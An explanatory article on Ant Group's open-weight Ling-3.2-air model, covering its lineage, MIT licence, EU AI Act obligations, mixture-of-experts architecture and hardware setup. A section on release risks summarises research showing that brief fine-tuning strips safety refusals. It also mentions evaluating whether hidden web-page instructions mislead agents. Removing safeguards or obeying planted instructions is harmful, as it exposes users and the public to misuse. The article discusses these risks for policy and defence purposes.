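# Ling-3.2-air: Ant Group's open-weight model for text, images and video

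## What Ant Group released in November 2026

Ling-3.2-air is an AI model from Ant Group, the Chinese financial-technology company behind the payment service Alipay. It takes in text, images and video but produces only text. Ant released it on 24 November 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Ant developed it mainly for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and use software tools.

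The files are on Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, two public sites where developers share models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave both addresses on the day of the release in *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026). The MIT license permits commercial use. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) emphasizes professional work over conversation, with Ant comparing the model to its earlier one on document production, office software and web browser tasks.

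IT之家 and TechNode both date the release to 24 November, but Local Model Watch's *「Ling-3.2-air」124BのマルチモーダルMoEモデル* (2026), an entry on a Japanese site that tracks downloadable models, lists the Hugging Face repository under 23 November, Japan time. Developers often set up a repository shortly before they announce it, which is probably what happened here.

### Ant Group, inclusionAI and Ant Ling

The same models appear under three names: Ant Group, inclusionAI and Ant Ling. Ant Group, the company, publishes them on Hugging Face as inclusionAI, and describes the collection there as its open-source projects working towards artificial general intelligence. LLM Reference, a catalogue of language models, lists inclusionAI as a research lab in Hangzhou, founded in 2023. Ant Ling is the brand of the platform where Ant runs the models for customers to use online.

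The Ling family is called Bailing (百灵, "lark") in Chinese, and that name appears in the technical files. Local Model Watch reports that the architecture label of Ling-3.2-air begins with "BailingMoeV3VL".

### Tokens, weights and the context window

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Ling-3.2-air has a fixed vocabulary of 157,184 tokens. To write, the model uses the prompt and any text it has already written to compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The software then picks one and adds it to the text. The two steps repeat for each new token, thousands of times for a long answer.

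The model picks each token partly by chance. The settings that Local Model Watch gives for Ling-3.2-air limit the choice to the 20 most probable tokens, and among those to the likeliest ones that together reach 95% of the probability. The temperature is set to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; a lower value would favour the likeliest tokens more strongly. The same question can therefore get different answers from one run to the next, so a single run is weak evidence of what a model can do. In some of its tests of an earlier model, Ling-3.0-flash, inclusionAI ran each task three times and took the average.

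The probabilities a model produces depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Ling-3.2-air has 124 billion parameters and uses 5.5 billion of them for each token. Parameters are also called "weights", as are the files that hold them. This model's files total about 120 gigabytes.

Ling-3.2-air has a context window of 256K (262,144) tokens, the most it can take into account at once. That is nearly 200,000 English words, at the usual estimate of three words to four tokens. The limit covers everything in the context, including instructions, documents, images and what the model has written so far.

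That is ample for a chat, but a model that works for hours on one task can still run out of room, and the software running it then has to discard something. In inclusionAI's search tests of Ling-3.0-flash, for example, when the record of the work reached 64K tokens, the software had it summarised, discarded the original and let the model continue from the summary.

### Thinking mode and agents

In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, so it takes time to produce and uses up context. Developers can turn the mode on or off with a setting in the request. For Ling-3.0-flash and its image-reading version, inclusionAI made thinking the default. The sample request for Ling-3.2-air turns it on explicitly.

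An agent is a model run in a loop. To fill in a spreadsheet from a folder of invoices, for example, the model first outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives the name of a tool and its inputs, such as the file to open. The software around the model opens the file and adds its contents to the context. The model then outputs the next call, perhaps to write a figure into a cell, and continues until it outputs a final message instead of a call. Every result stays in the context, so a long context window matters more for agents than for conversation.

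Ling-3.2-air never opens a file itself. *LingSante-3.1-air-VL*, the model card (the description published alongside the weights) from Ant's inclusionAI for a medical relative of Ling-3.2-air, says that search, tool use and work on a screen all need an outside environment that provides the tools, keeps track of the state of things and checks the actions. Someone who downloads Ling-3.2-air gets the part that chooses the next step and has to supply the rest, including the spreadsheet or browser and permission to use it. TechNode notes that the release comes with instructions for SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models on one's own hardware, but these only cover running the model.

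### The Ling family from April to November 2026

Ant has published Ling models since at least May 2025, when the first Ling release appeared on the Ant Ling blog. Ling-3.2-air is part of a much faster series of releases that began in April 2026.

**Ling-2.6-flash** came first, on 23 April, and CnTechPost's *Ant Group open-sources Ling-2.6-flash, targeting agent workflows* (2026) reported the open release on 29 April. It has 104 billion parameters, 7.4 billion of them active on each token. (Ant's blog misplaces the decimal point and gives the total as 10.4 billion.) The model was promoted as economical, and inclusionAI's model card, *Ling-2.6-flash*, questions whether everyday agent work needs long stretches of reasoning, given what the tokens cost.

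At that time, Ant kept its reasoning models in a separate line called Ring. Ant Ling's *Changelog*, which gives launches in order but without dates, lists the flagship Ling-2.6-1T followed by Ring-2.6-1T. The "1T" stands for a trillion parameters. Users of the Ring model could choose between two levels of reasoning effort.

**Ling-3.0-flash**, announced on 24 July, combined the two lines in a single model with a thinking mode that users can turn off. It has 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, and handles only text. inclusionAI reported that it matched or beat Ring-2.6-1T on key tests at about an eighth of the size. During training, the model practised coding, research and general agent tasks in more than 10,000 interactive environments, so Ant was already shifting its focus towards agents four months before Ling-3.2-air.

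Ant then released the weights of the base model in August, along with checkpoints from several stages of training. A base model has completed the first and longest phase of training, but developers have not yet taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Ant said on 21 August that it wanted others to be able to shape the next step with their own data. On 13 August it had released a much smaller related model, Ling-3.0-tiny, which has 7.9 billion parameters and can run on a MacBook.

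**Ling-3.0-flash-VL** ("vision-language"), which LLM Reference dates to 4 September, is Ant's extension of Ling-3.0-flash to images and video. The extension brought the active parameters to 5.5 billion and left the total at 124 billion. inclusionAI argued that a model that can recognize what is on a web page or in a program's window can turn it into a sequence of actions, and that much office work happens in programs that can be operated only through their windows. Ant uses this model as the baseline for Ling-3.2-air.

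**Ling-3.1-flash** is another text model, but much larger, with 560 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active. TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026) reported the launch on 30 September, and its *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026) reported that the weights followed in mid-October. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash*, lists a context window of one million tokens, about four times that of the smaller models, and the same MIT license.

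**Ling-3.2-flash** has the same size and context window and adds support for images and video. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) dates the release to 5 November, while *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026) dates the announcement to 6 November. Ant launched the model as a hosted service with a chat page and an API, free for the first two weeks. It highlighted agent work, three-dimensional scenes and medicine.

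**Ling-3.2-air** followed less than three weeks later. Despite the new version number, it is closely related to the September model, Ling-3.0-flash-VL. IT之家 reports that it continues that model's "native multimodal" architecture, Ant's term for a model that trains on text, images and video together. The total and active parameter counts are the same, and the SGLang package that Local Model Watch lists for running Ling-3.2-air has "Ling-3.0-flash-VL" in its name. Any improvement over the earlier model must therefore come from further training or from differences in how Ant ran the tests, rather than from a bigger network.

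### What "flash" and "air" mean

Ant Group's size labels have changed meaning between versions. "Flash" meant 104 billion parameters in version 2.6, 124 billion in version 3.0, and 560 billion from version 3.1 on, so Ant renamed the 124-billion size "air".

| Version | 104 to 124 billion parameters | 560 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | Ling-2.6-flash | | Ling-2.6-1T, Ring-2.6-1T |
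| 3.0 | Ling-3.0-flash, Ling-3.0-flash-VL | | |
| 3.1 | LingSante-3.1-air-VL (medical) | Ling-3.1-flash | |
| 3.2 | Ling-3.2-air | Ling-3.2-flash | |

Ling-3.2-air is descended from Ling-3.0-flash through Ling-3.0-flash-VL (left-hand column of the table). Despite the similar names, it is not a cut-down Ling-3.2-flash or a successor to Ling-3.1-flash, both of which are more than four times its size.

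The medical model in that column, LingSante-3.1-air-VL, is a side branch that Ant's healthcare team built on Ling-3.0-flash-VL for work such as imaging reports and recognizing skin diseases. Like that model, it has 124 billion parameters and a 256K window. Ant dropped "VL" from the names in version 3.2 because both models in that version can process images.

The name "Flash" now refers to a model of a different size and rank. In version 2.6, Flash was the economical model, well below the trillion-parameter flagship. Ant Ling's home page, *Built for real tasks, making high-frequency intelligence within reach*, now labels Ling-3.1-flash the flagship, and the changelog lists no trillion-parameter model after version 2.6. The economical model is now called "Air".

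### Ling and Ming

Ant has a second model family, Ming. The home page still presents Ling as the language models and Ming as the models that both understand and generate text, images, audio and video. Ling handled only text until September, but its newer models also process images and video, so the two families now overlap.

Ming models still differ in that they handle sound and can produce output other than text. *Ming-Omni* (2025), a paper from Ant's researchers, describes a Ming model built around a Ling model. Separate encoders turn text, images, audio and video into tokens, and the Ling model processes them all, with extra components that direct each kind of input to suitable parts of the network. The combined system can generate speech and images. According to Ant Ling's documentation, a later model, Ming-Flash-Omni, can also edit images.

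Ant has since also split some of these abilities into specialised models. The changelog lists separate Ming releases for speech recognition, speech synthesis, audio understanding and image design. Ling-3.2-air does none of these tasks. It can answer questions about the images in a video, but a spoken reply or an illustration has to come from another model, which an agent could call as a tool.

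## What the MIT license allows, and what was not released

Ant released Ling-3.2-air under the MIT license, a permissive software license that dates from the 1980s. Anyone may use, change, share or sell the model without paying Ant or asking for permission. The license covers only what Ant published, and it does not require the company to explain how it trained the model or on what data.

### The license clause by clause

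The MIT license runs to fewer than 200 words. It permits anyone who obtains a copy of the model to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" it. Modifying a language model includes fine-tuning it (training it further on one's own examples) and storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Sublicensing lets a company pass the model on under its own terms. The permission has no end date and covers any use.

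The license's only condition is that anyone who passes on the model, or a substantial part of it, must include the copyright notice and the license text. In practice this means keeping a small text file with the weights.

The last clause is a disclaimer in which Ant supplies the model "as is", promises nothing about its quality and accepts no liability for what happens when people use it. If an agent running on Ling-3.2-air deletes a customer's records, the company that deployed the agent has to deal with the damage. Consumer law in some countries limits such disclaimers, but a business that downloads a free model should not expect compensation from its maker.

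The MIT license was written for software, and it fits model weights imperfectly because they are numbers produced by an automated process. US copyright law protects only works with a human author, and whether weights qualify is unsettled. If they don't, nobody needs Ant's permission to copy them, and Ant may be unable to enforce the requirement to keep the license notice. This makes little difference to downloaders, since Ant has invited them to use the model either way.

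Ant can license only its own rights. If the model reproduces a passage from a copyrighted book and a customer publishes it, the MIT license does not protect the customer from a copyright claim by the book's author.

### Selling, compressing and misusing the model

The license allows a company to fine-tune Ling-3.2-air on insurance claims, for example, sell access through a website, and keep its version secret. The company does not have to mention Ling, because the notice must accompany copies of the model and the website's customers receive only answers. If the company later ships the weights to a customer to run in-house, it must include the notice.

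The license also allows compressed copies. Ant distributes the model at about eight bits per weight, and a firm that compresses it to four bits so it runs on cheaper hardware may publish or sell the result with the notice attached. Local Model Watch reports that some copies have already been converted to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Ant's own files use the safetensors format.

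If the firm instead trains a small new model to imitate Ling-3.2-air's answers, the new model is probably not a copy, because it contains none of Ant's weights. The MIT license also sets no conditions on what people do with a model's answers.

The license also allows surveillance. Ling-3.2-air can process video, so a security company could have it describe what each person in a recording is doing, and the license gives Ant no grounds for withdrawing permission. Any limits come from the law where the system runs. In the European Union, the rules bind users even if the model was free. The AI Act bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and data protection law applies to footage of identifiable people.

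### Apache 2.0 and custom licenses

The main alternative among permissive licenses is Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. It allows much the same uses as the MIT license, but it requires people who share a modified version to mark the files they changed, and it explicitly covers patents.

A patent can cover a method, such as a way of routing tokens through a network, even if someone else writes the code from scratch. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor gives users a license to any of its patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues someone claiming that the software infringes a patent loses that license. The MIT license has no explicit patent terms. Many lawyers think that permission to use and sell something implies permission under the giver's patents, but this is an interpretation, and a cautious legal department would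 prefer to have it in writing.

Ant seems unlikely to sue people for using a model it released to them. But neither license protects users against patents held by other companies, and Ling-3.2-air relies heavily on an attention method from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company.

Some developers write their own licenses, usually to restrict large competitors or risky uses. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, and prohibits certain uses for everyone else. Meta also withheld the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from companies based in the European Union, so a software firm in Berlin can build a product on Ling-3.2-air but not on Llama 4.

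Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT license with one added condition. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K2". Ant attached no such condition to Ling-3.2-air.

If a license forbids certain uses, the developer can take legal action against someone who breaks it. But the developer first has to find out how that person is using the model on their own computer, which is rarely possible.

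### Open weights and open source

The November release does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, although IT之家 described it that way and Ant generally uses the term for its models. The Initiative is the non-profit organisation that approves open-source software licenses.

People need different things to change a model than to change ordinary software. A programmer with a program's source code can see how it works and rebuild it. A model's weights are billions of numbers. People can use them to run the model and train it further, but can learn little from them about how it came to behave as it does.

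The initiative therefore published *The Open Source AI Definition* in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data itself if, for instance, privacy law forbids it, but they have to describe it and say where others can get the parts that are available. Some free-software advocates consider even this too lenient, since nobody can truly rebuild a model without the data.

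A few models meet the definition, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI. Ling-3.2-air meets the requirement on weights but, from what Ant has disclosed, not those on training code and data, so "open weights" is the accurate term for it.

### What Ant published and what it held back

For Ling-3.2-air, Ant published the finished weights, the main architectural figures, a set of test scores, and instructions for running the model. It also seems to have included some code, since the SGLang launch command that Local Model Watch reproduces includes `--trust-remote-code`. This option lets the server run Python files from the model's own repository, so a careful user would read those files first.

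The weights are in FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits instead of the usual sixteen, which halves the download size. Developers can still fine-tune the model, but they cannot recover the precision lost in the smaller format.

No account of the release mentions training data, training code, a technical report or a base model. Ant has published general-purpose training tools, such as its reinforcement learning system AReaL, but these don't show how it trained this model. The closest it has come to describing its method is a September post on Ant Ling's *Blog* about turning Ling-3.0-flash into a specialist. Ant lists parts of the process there, including further training on a professional field, practice with tools, and tests written by experts, but not in enough detail to help anyone repeat the work.

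Ant had released more in August, when it published base models. 智东西's *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) reported six checkpoints, or saved copies, three each for Ling-3.0-tiny and Ling-3.0-flash: one from the end of pre-training, one from the mid-training that follows, and the completed base model.

Ant made the completed base models using a method called "warmup-stable and merge". Developers normally reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of pre-training. This improves the model but makes it harder to resume training later. Ant instead kept the rate steady and took a weighted average of several checkpoints. According to 智东西, this makes the result better suited to continued training on new data. The two models share a training recipe, so a research group can test an idea on Ling-3.0-tiny using less compute and repeat it on the larger model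 only if it works.

These checkpoints are somewhat useful to people interested in Ling-3.2-air, but they handle only text and predate all the training that separates Ling-3.2-air from Ling-3.0-flash. If further training raised Ling-3.2-air's scores above its predecessor's, Ant has not published that work.

### Are the weights of Ling-3.2-flash public?

Ling-3.2-flash, the larger model in the same generation, does not appear to have public weights. TechNode and Ant Ling mention only the chat page and the API, and no weights had surfaced by early December. *Ling*, the overview page of Ant Group's developer documentation, lists the model without mentioning weights, but this is weak evidence because the entry for Ling-3.1-flash doesn't mention them either, and that model's weights are public.

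Ant may only be delaying the release, since it has usually offered a new model as a service first and published the weights one or two weeks later.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-flash | 23 April | 29 April | 6 days |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 24 July | 7 August | 14 days |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 30 September | 15 October | 15 days |
| Ling-3.2-flash | 5 November | none found | a month so far |
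| Ling-3.2-air | 24 November | 24 November | same day |

A month is already twice as long as any earlier interval in the table. Ant Group describes all its research results as open source on the same documentation page, but Ling-3.2-flash is not currently open source.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies under them since August 2026. The rules cover any company, wherever it is based, that puts such a model on the European market, including as a free public download.

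In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission gave a rough test for a general-purpose model. The model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Ling-3.2-air almost certainly qualifies. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for every token. One Ling-3.0-flash checkpoint has "30T" in its name, probably for 30 trillion tokens, which gives this estimate for the first phase of training:

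6 × 5.1 billion parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to carry out safety evaluations and report serious incidents. Ant would have had to do about ten times more training to reach that level, which is very unlikely for a model of this size.

The main duties of developers below the upper threshold are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act waives the first two for models under a free and open-source license if the weights and information about the architecture and use are public. The waiver does not require releasing training code or data, so Ling-3.2-air can qualify as open source under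 European law without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. In the Commission's template for the summary, also from July 2025, developers name the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, and state whether they used private, user or AI-generated data. They do not have to list individual works.

inclusionAI included a section called "Training Content Summary" in the model card for Ling-3.1-flash. No such summary has come to light for Ling-3.2-air. Local Model Watch goes through the card's specifications, scores and launch commands without mentioning one, but its readers mostly want to know whether a model will run on their hardware, so it could easily have left this out.

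The insurance company from the earlier example would probably not take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the further training uses more than a third of the original computation. By the estimate above, that threshold is about 3 × 10²³ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

### Safety documentation

There is also no known safety evaluation of Ling-3.2-air. Such an evaluation would typically measure how often the model helps with dangerous requests, or how easily hidden instructions on a web page can mislead it. The second test is especially important for a model that operates browsers and office software for users.

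On the model card for inclusionAI's *Ling-3.0-flash-Sante*, a healthcare version of Ling-3.0-flash, Ant warns that this is a research model, not a medical device, and that high-stakes use requires review by a qualified person. inclusionAI gives a similar warning for LingSante-3.1-air-VL. Both models carry the MIT license, so a clinic that ignored these warnings would not breach the license, though it might break the law on medical devices.

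### A release that Ant cannot take back

Ant released the weights of Ling-3.2-air on 24 November, so it cannot correct faults in copies that other people run, block abusive users of those copies or shut them down, as it could if it only ran the model as a service. Ant could delete the files from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded them would still have their copies, and the license lets them publish those copies again.

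The White House made the case for accepting this in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that researchers need them for rigorous experiments. The plan aimed to promote American models, but its arguments apply equally to a Chinese one. For example, a European bank that might hesitate to send customer records to Ant's servers could run Ling-3.2-air on its own machines without sending Ant any data.

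Ant gave a further reason when it released the weights of Ling-3.1-flash in October. It wanted teams to be able to check the model's abilities and efficiency on their own tasks and hardware, according to the Chinese news site DoNews. Outsiders can do the same with Ling-3.2-air.

One reason for caution is that models learn through training to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can remove those refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that training on ten harmful examples, for less than a dollar, was enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ling-3.2-air needs server hardware, so fewer people could do this at home, but one person with access to a server could publish the altered weights for everyone else.

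Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not visibly weaken the models' other abilities, and they resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on it. They could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool would be less well protected. Since Ant has not described its training data, outsiders can't tell whether it filtered anything.

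Developers can also test the worst case before a release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The larger version of gpt-oss is close to Ling-3.2-air in size, with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, and it added only slightly to what other open models could already do in biology. OpenAI used this result in deciding to publish the weights.

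The comparison with models that are already public probably favours Ant too. The much larger Ling-3.1-flash had been available under the same license for almost six weeks, so anyone with harmful aims and enough hardware already had an alternative. However, Ling-3.2-air is cheaper to run, and Ant trained it to carry out long tasks with tools, which could be as useful for fraud as for office work. Finding out how much that adds to the risk would take a test like OpenAI's, which outside researchers could now run.

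## Mixture of experts: 124 billion parameters, 5.5 billion at work

Ling-3.2-air is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain hundreds of small networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model therefore uses only 5.5 billion of its 124 billion parameters to process a token. This saves a lot of computation but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the machine has to keep every expert loaded.

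### How an expert layer works

The model has 42 layers, and every token goes through all of them in order. Inside the network, each token is a list of 2,560 numbers, which each layer changes a little. The first half of a layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second half, the feed-forward network, then processes each token separately.

In an ordinary ("dense") model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. Ling-3.2-air has dense networks in just two layers. The other 40 each have 512 experts to choose from, plus one shared expert that every token uses. A token passes through an expert layer as follows:

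1. The router, a small matrix, turns the token's 2,560 numbers into 512 scores, one per expert.
2. The layer selects the eight experts with the highest scores and skips the other 504.
3. The eight selected experts and the shared expert each process the token and output a new list of 2,560 numbers.
4. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight that depends on its score, and adds up the results together with the shared expert's output.

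As a formula, with x for the token, E for the experts and g for the weights:

output = E_shared(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

NVIDIA lists the router settings of Ling 2.0, an earlier generation, in its developer documentation. In Ling 2.0, a sigmoid function converts each score to a number between 0 and 1, and the layer divides the scores of the eight selected experts by their sum to get the weights. If the eight scores add up to 4, an expert with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2. Ling-3.2-air probably works the same way.

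Each expert consists of three matrices. Two of them each turn the 2,560 numbers into a list of 768. The expert passes one list through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the two lists number by number, and uses the third matrix to turn the result back into 2,560 numbers. The dense networks are 6,144 wide, which is eight times 768, so a token gets nearly the same amount of computation in both types of layer.

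The router selects eight of the 512 experts separately for each token in every layer. There are about 10¹⁷ possible combinations, so using many small experts allows much finer choices than using a few large ones. In the standard method, nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. The router and the experts train together, and the resulting division of work may not match any category that people would recognize.

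### Load balancing

If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would process 8 out of every 512, or one in 64. Training alone does not produce an even spread. An expert that happens to score well early gets more tokens and learns more, so the router learns to score it even higher. A few experts can end up with most of the tokens, while the others learn almost nothing but still take up memory.

Uneven use also wastes hardware. Suppose four GPUs hold 128 experts each. If half the tokens in a batch need experts on the same GPU, the other three finish their work early and sit idle until it is done.

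One remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty sends tokens to unsuitable experts. The alternative, which DeepSeek popularized with its V3 model, is to give each expert a bias, a number that the layer adds to the expert's score when selecting the top eight. During training, the software raises the bias of experts that get too few tokens and lowers it for those that get too many. The weights in the final sum still come from the original scores, without the bias.

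NVIDIA's settings for Ling 2.0 turn on this expert bias, so Ant was already using the method a generation earlier. How evenly Ling-3.2-air spreads tokens across its experts is unknown, though anyone who runs the model could measure it.

### Where the parameters are

The published configuration is detailed enough to check Ant's parameter counts. An expert has three matrices of 2,560 by 768 numbers:

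3 × 2,560 × 768 = 5,898,240 parameters, or about 5.9 million

The model has 512 experts in each of its 40 layers, or 20,480 in total, with 120.8 billion parameters between them. *Ling-3.0-flash-VL-NVFP4-MP*, a compressed copy of the predecessor by Hugging Face user r0b0tlab, provides an independent check on the number of experts. It contains 61,440 expert matrices, exactly three for each of the 20,480 experts.

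A token uses nine experts per layer, including the shared one:

9 × 40 × 5.9 million ≈ 2.1 billion parameters

The remaining 3.4 billion or so of the 5.5 billion active parameters include two tables of about 0.4 billion parameters each. The first holds 2,560 numbers for each of the 157,184 tokens in the vocabulary and converts text into the form the network uses. The second converts the network's output into a score for every possible next token.

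Most of the rest is attention, which every token uses in full. The configuration does not give attention's size directly, but *inclusionAI/Ling-3.0-flash*, vLLM's guide to running the text-only relative, gives a total of 124.4 billion parameters for the same 42 layers. Subtracting everything else from that total leaves 2.4 billion for attention and a few small components.

| Part | Parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) |
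|---|---|---|
| 512 selectable experts in each of 40 layers | 120.80 | 1.89 |
| Shared experts | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward networks of the two dense layers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Routers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Input and output tables | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attention and small components (by subtraction) | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| **Language model** | **124.4** | **5.5** |

The selectable experts therefore account for 97% of all parameters but only about a third of the active ones. Attention uses more parameters per token than the selectable experts do.

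The table also suggests an explanation for a small puzzle in Ant's figures. Ant gives Ling-3.0-flash 5.1 billion active parameters, and its image-reading successors 5.5 billion. Without the input table, the sum above comes to 5.1 billion. Leaving the table out is reasonable, since the model only looks up one row of it per token. vLLM counts 5.5 billion for the text-only model as well, while SGLang's *Ling-3.0-flash-VL*, a guide to running the predecessor, gives 5.1 billion for the version that reads images. The apparent growth between the two models may therefore be only a change in counting. (The vision encoder also has about 0.4 billion parameters, so Ant may have added that instead.)

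Ling-3.2-air activates an unusually small share of its parameters for a model of its size. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of fact sheets on open models, lists an experimental Qwen model that uses 6 billion of 125 billion parameters, a Poolside model that uses 8 billion of 118 billion, and an NVIDIA Nemotron model that uses 12 billion of 120 billion. All three need about as much memory for their main networks as Ling-3.2-air does, but the Nemotron model does more than twice as much computation per token. Some much larger models activate an even smaller share. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, activates 3.7% of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

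### The extra 3 billion

Local Model Watch counts 127.9 billion parameters in the files of Ling-3.2-air, almost 4 billion more than Ant's figure. The vision encoder accounts for about 0.4 billion of the difference. The rest is almost certainly a 43rd layer that predicts further tokens.

Ling-3.0-flash has such a layer, and vLLM gives its size as 3.1 billion parameters. That is about the expected size of one more expert layer, since 513 experts have 3.03 billion parameters, not counting attention. vLLM's *inclusionAI/Ling-3.0-flash-VL* gives the predecessor's total without this layer as 124.85 billion. Adding 3.1 billion makes 127.95 billion, which matches the files of Ling-3.2-air to within rounding.

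The launch command for Ling-3.2-air also suggests that the model has a built-in prediction layer. It includes `--speculative-algorithm NEXTN`, an option that uses such a layer, and names no separate model for prediction. SGLang's guide to Ling-3.0-flash-VL states that the predecessor lacked this layer and so didn't have the option. The layer is the only visible change in the network between the two models.

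The layer speeds up writing through speculative decoding. Normally the model produces one token per pass through the network. Here, the small extra layer drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass. Suppose the text so far is "The contract expires at the" and the draft is "end of March". If the main model accepts "end of" but rejects "March", the software keeps the two accepted words and takes the next one, perhaps "the", from the main model, so one pass produces three words instead of one.

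vLLM's *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs* (2026) explains that the check preserves the main model's output behaviour. The extra layer should therefore affect the model's speed but not its test scores. It saves more time when more of the drafts are right. vLLM's setup for Ling-3.0-flash drafts three tokens at a time.

Speculative decoding helps most when the machine serves one person. SGLang's *Ling-3.0-flash* recommends it for quick replies in a chat but turns it off when a server handles many requests at once, because drafting and checking then take more time than they save.

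### Memory and computation

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. For Ling-3.2-air that is about 11 billion operations, compared with 248 billion for a dense model of 124 billion parameters. (This leaves out the work of comparing a token with earlier ones, which depends on the length of the text.)

Memory depends on all the parameters. Ant's files use an average of 8.08 bits for each one, according to Local Model Watch:

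127.9 billion × 8.08 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 129 billion bytes

That is 129 gigabytes (GB), or 120 gibibytes (GiB), a slightly larger binary unit that much software uses. Local Model Watch gives the figure as 120.4 GB, but the unit is evidently GiB. It adds 20% for working memory, for a total of 144.5 GiB, or 155 GB. This is a rough estimate, since long texts and simultaneous users both increase the memory needed.

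Loading only the experts that a text uses would save little memory, because almost any text uses nearly all of them. If the router's choices were even and independent, a passage of 300 tokens would use about 99% of the experts in every layer. A computer can keep some experts in its ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, but fetching them from there is much slower.

Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, uses all of its 27 billion parameters on every token. At eight bits per parameter, its weights take up only about 27 GB, so it fits on a much cheaper GPU than Ling-3.2-air does, but it requires about five times as much computation per token. Ling-3.2-air is better for an organisation that already has a large server and wants fast answers.

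Some of the speed advantage disappears when several people use the model at once. For a single user, the machine spends much of its time reading the active weights from memory. A dense model can read its weights once and apply them to 16 users' tokens together. In a mixture of experts, those tokens mostly use different experts, so the machine has far more to read. With even, independent routing, 16 tokens would use about 114 experts in each layer, compared with eight for one token. On a small NVIDIA machine, r0b0tlab's compressed version of the predecessor produced 42.4 tokens per second for one user and 164.8 for 16 users combined, so each of the 16 users received text at about a quarter of the single-user speed.

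### The four-GPU setup

The recommended command runs Ling-3.2-air on four GPUs with SGLang. It sets the context window to the full 262,144 tokens and turns on speculative decoding. Local Model Watch, which reproduces the command, does not specify the type of GPU.

To run the predecessor with 16-bit weights, which take up about 250 GB, inclusionAI recommends four GPUs with 141 GB each, such as NVIDIA's H200, or eight with 80 GB. At eight bits, two H200s, two 80 GB H100s, or one of the newer B200s or B300s are enough, according to SGLang's guide. Ling-3.2-air's files are only 3 GB larger than the predecessor's eight-bit version, so two H200s should be enough for it too. Two more would add speed and room for more users.

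The option `--tp 4` in the command could cause trouble because it splits each matrix into four parts, one for each GPU. In the predecessor's eight-bit version, weights share a scaling factor in blocks of 128 by 128, and SGLang requires whole blocks on each GPU. But an expert is 768 wide, so each GPU gets 192 columns, or one and a half blocks. According to SGLang's guide, the model then fails to load.

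A newer SGLang version may have removed this limit for Ling-3.2-air. Anyone who gets an error can try adding `--ep 4`, which keeps the experts whole and gives each GPU 128 of them per layer. vLLM's code instead pads the matrices with zeros until they divide evenly.

Local Model Watch also found that on 24 November llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, listed the model's architecture as supported, but MLX, which is for Apple computers, did not. A listing does not guarantee that every feature works. For example, r0b0tlab got the model's predecessor to read images with a modified copy of vLLM but could not use video.

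### Request settings

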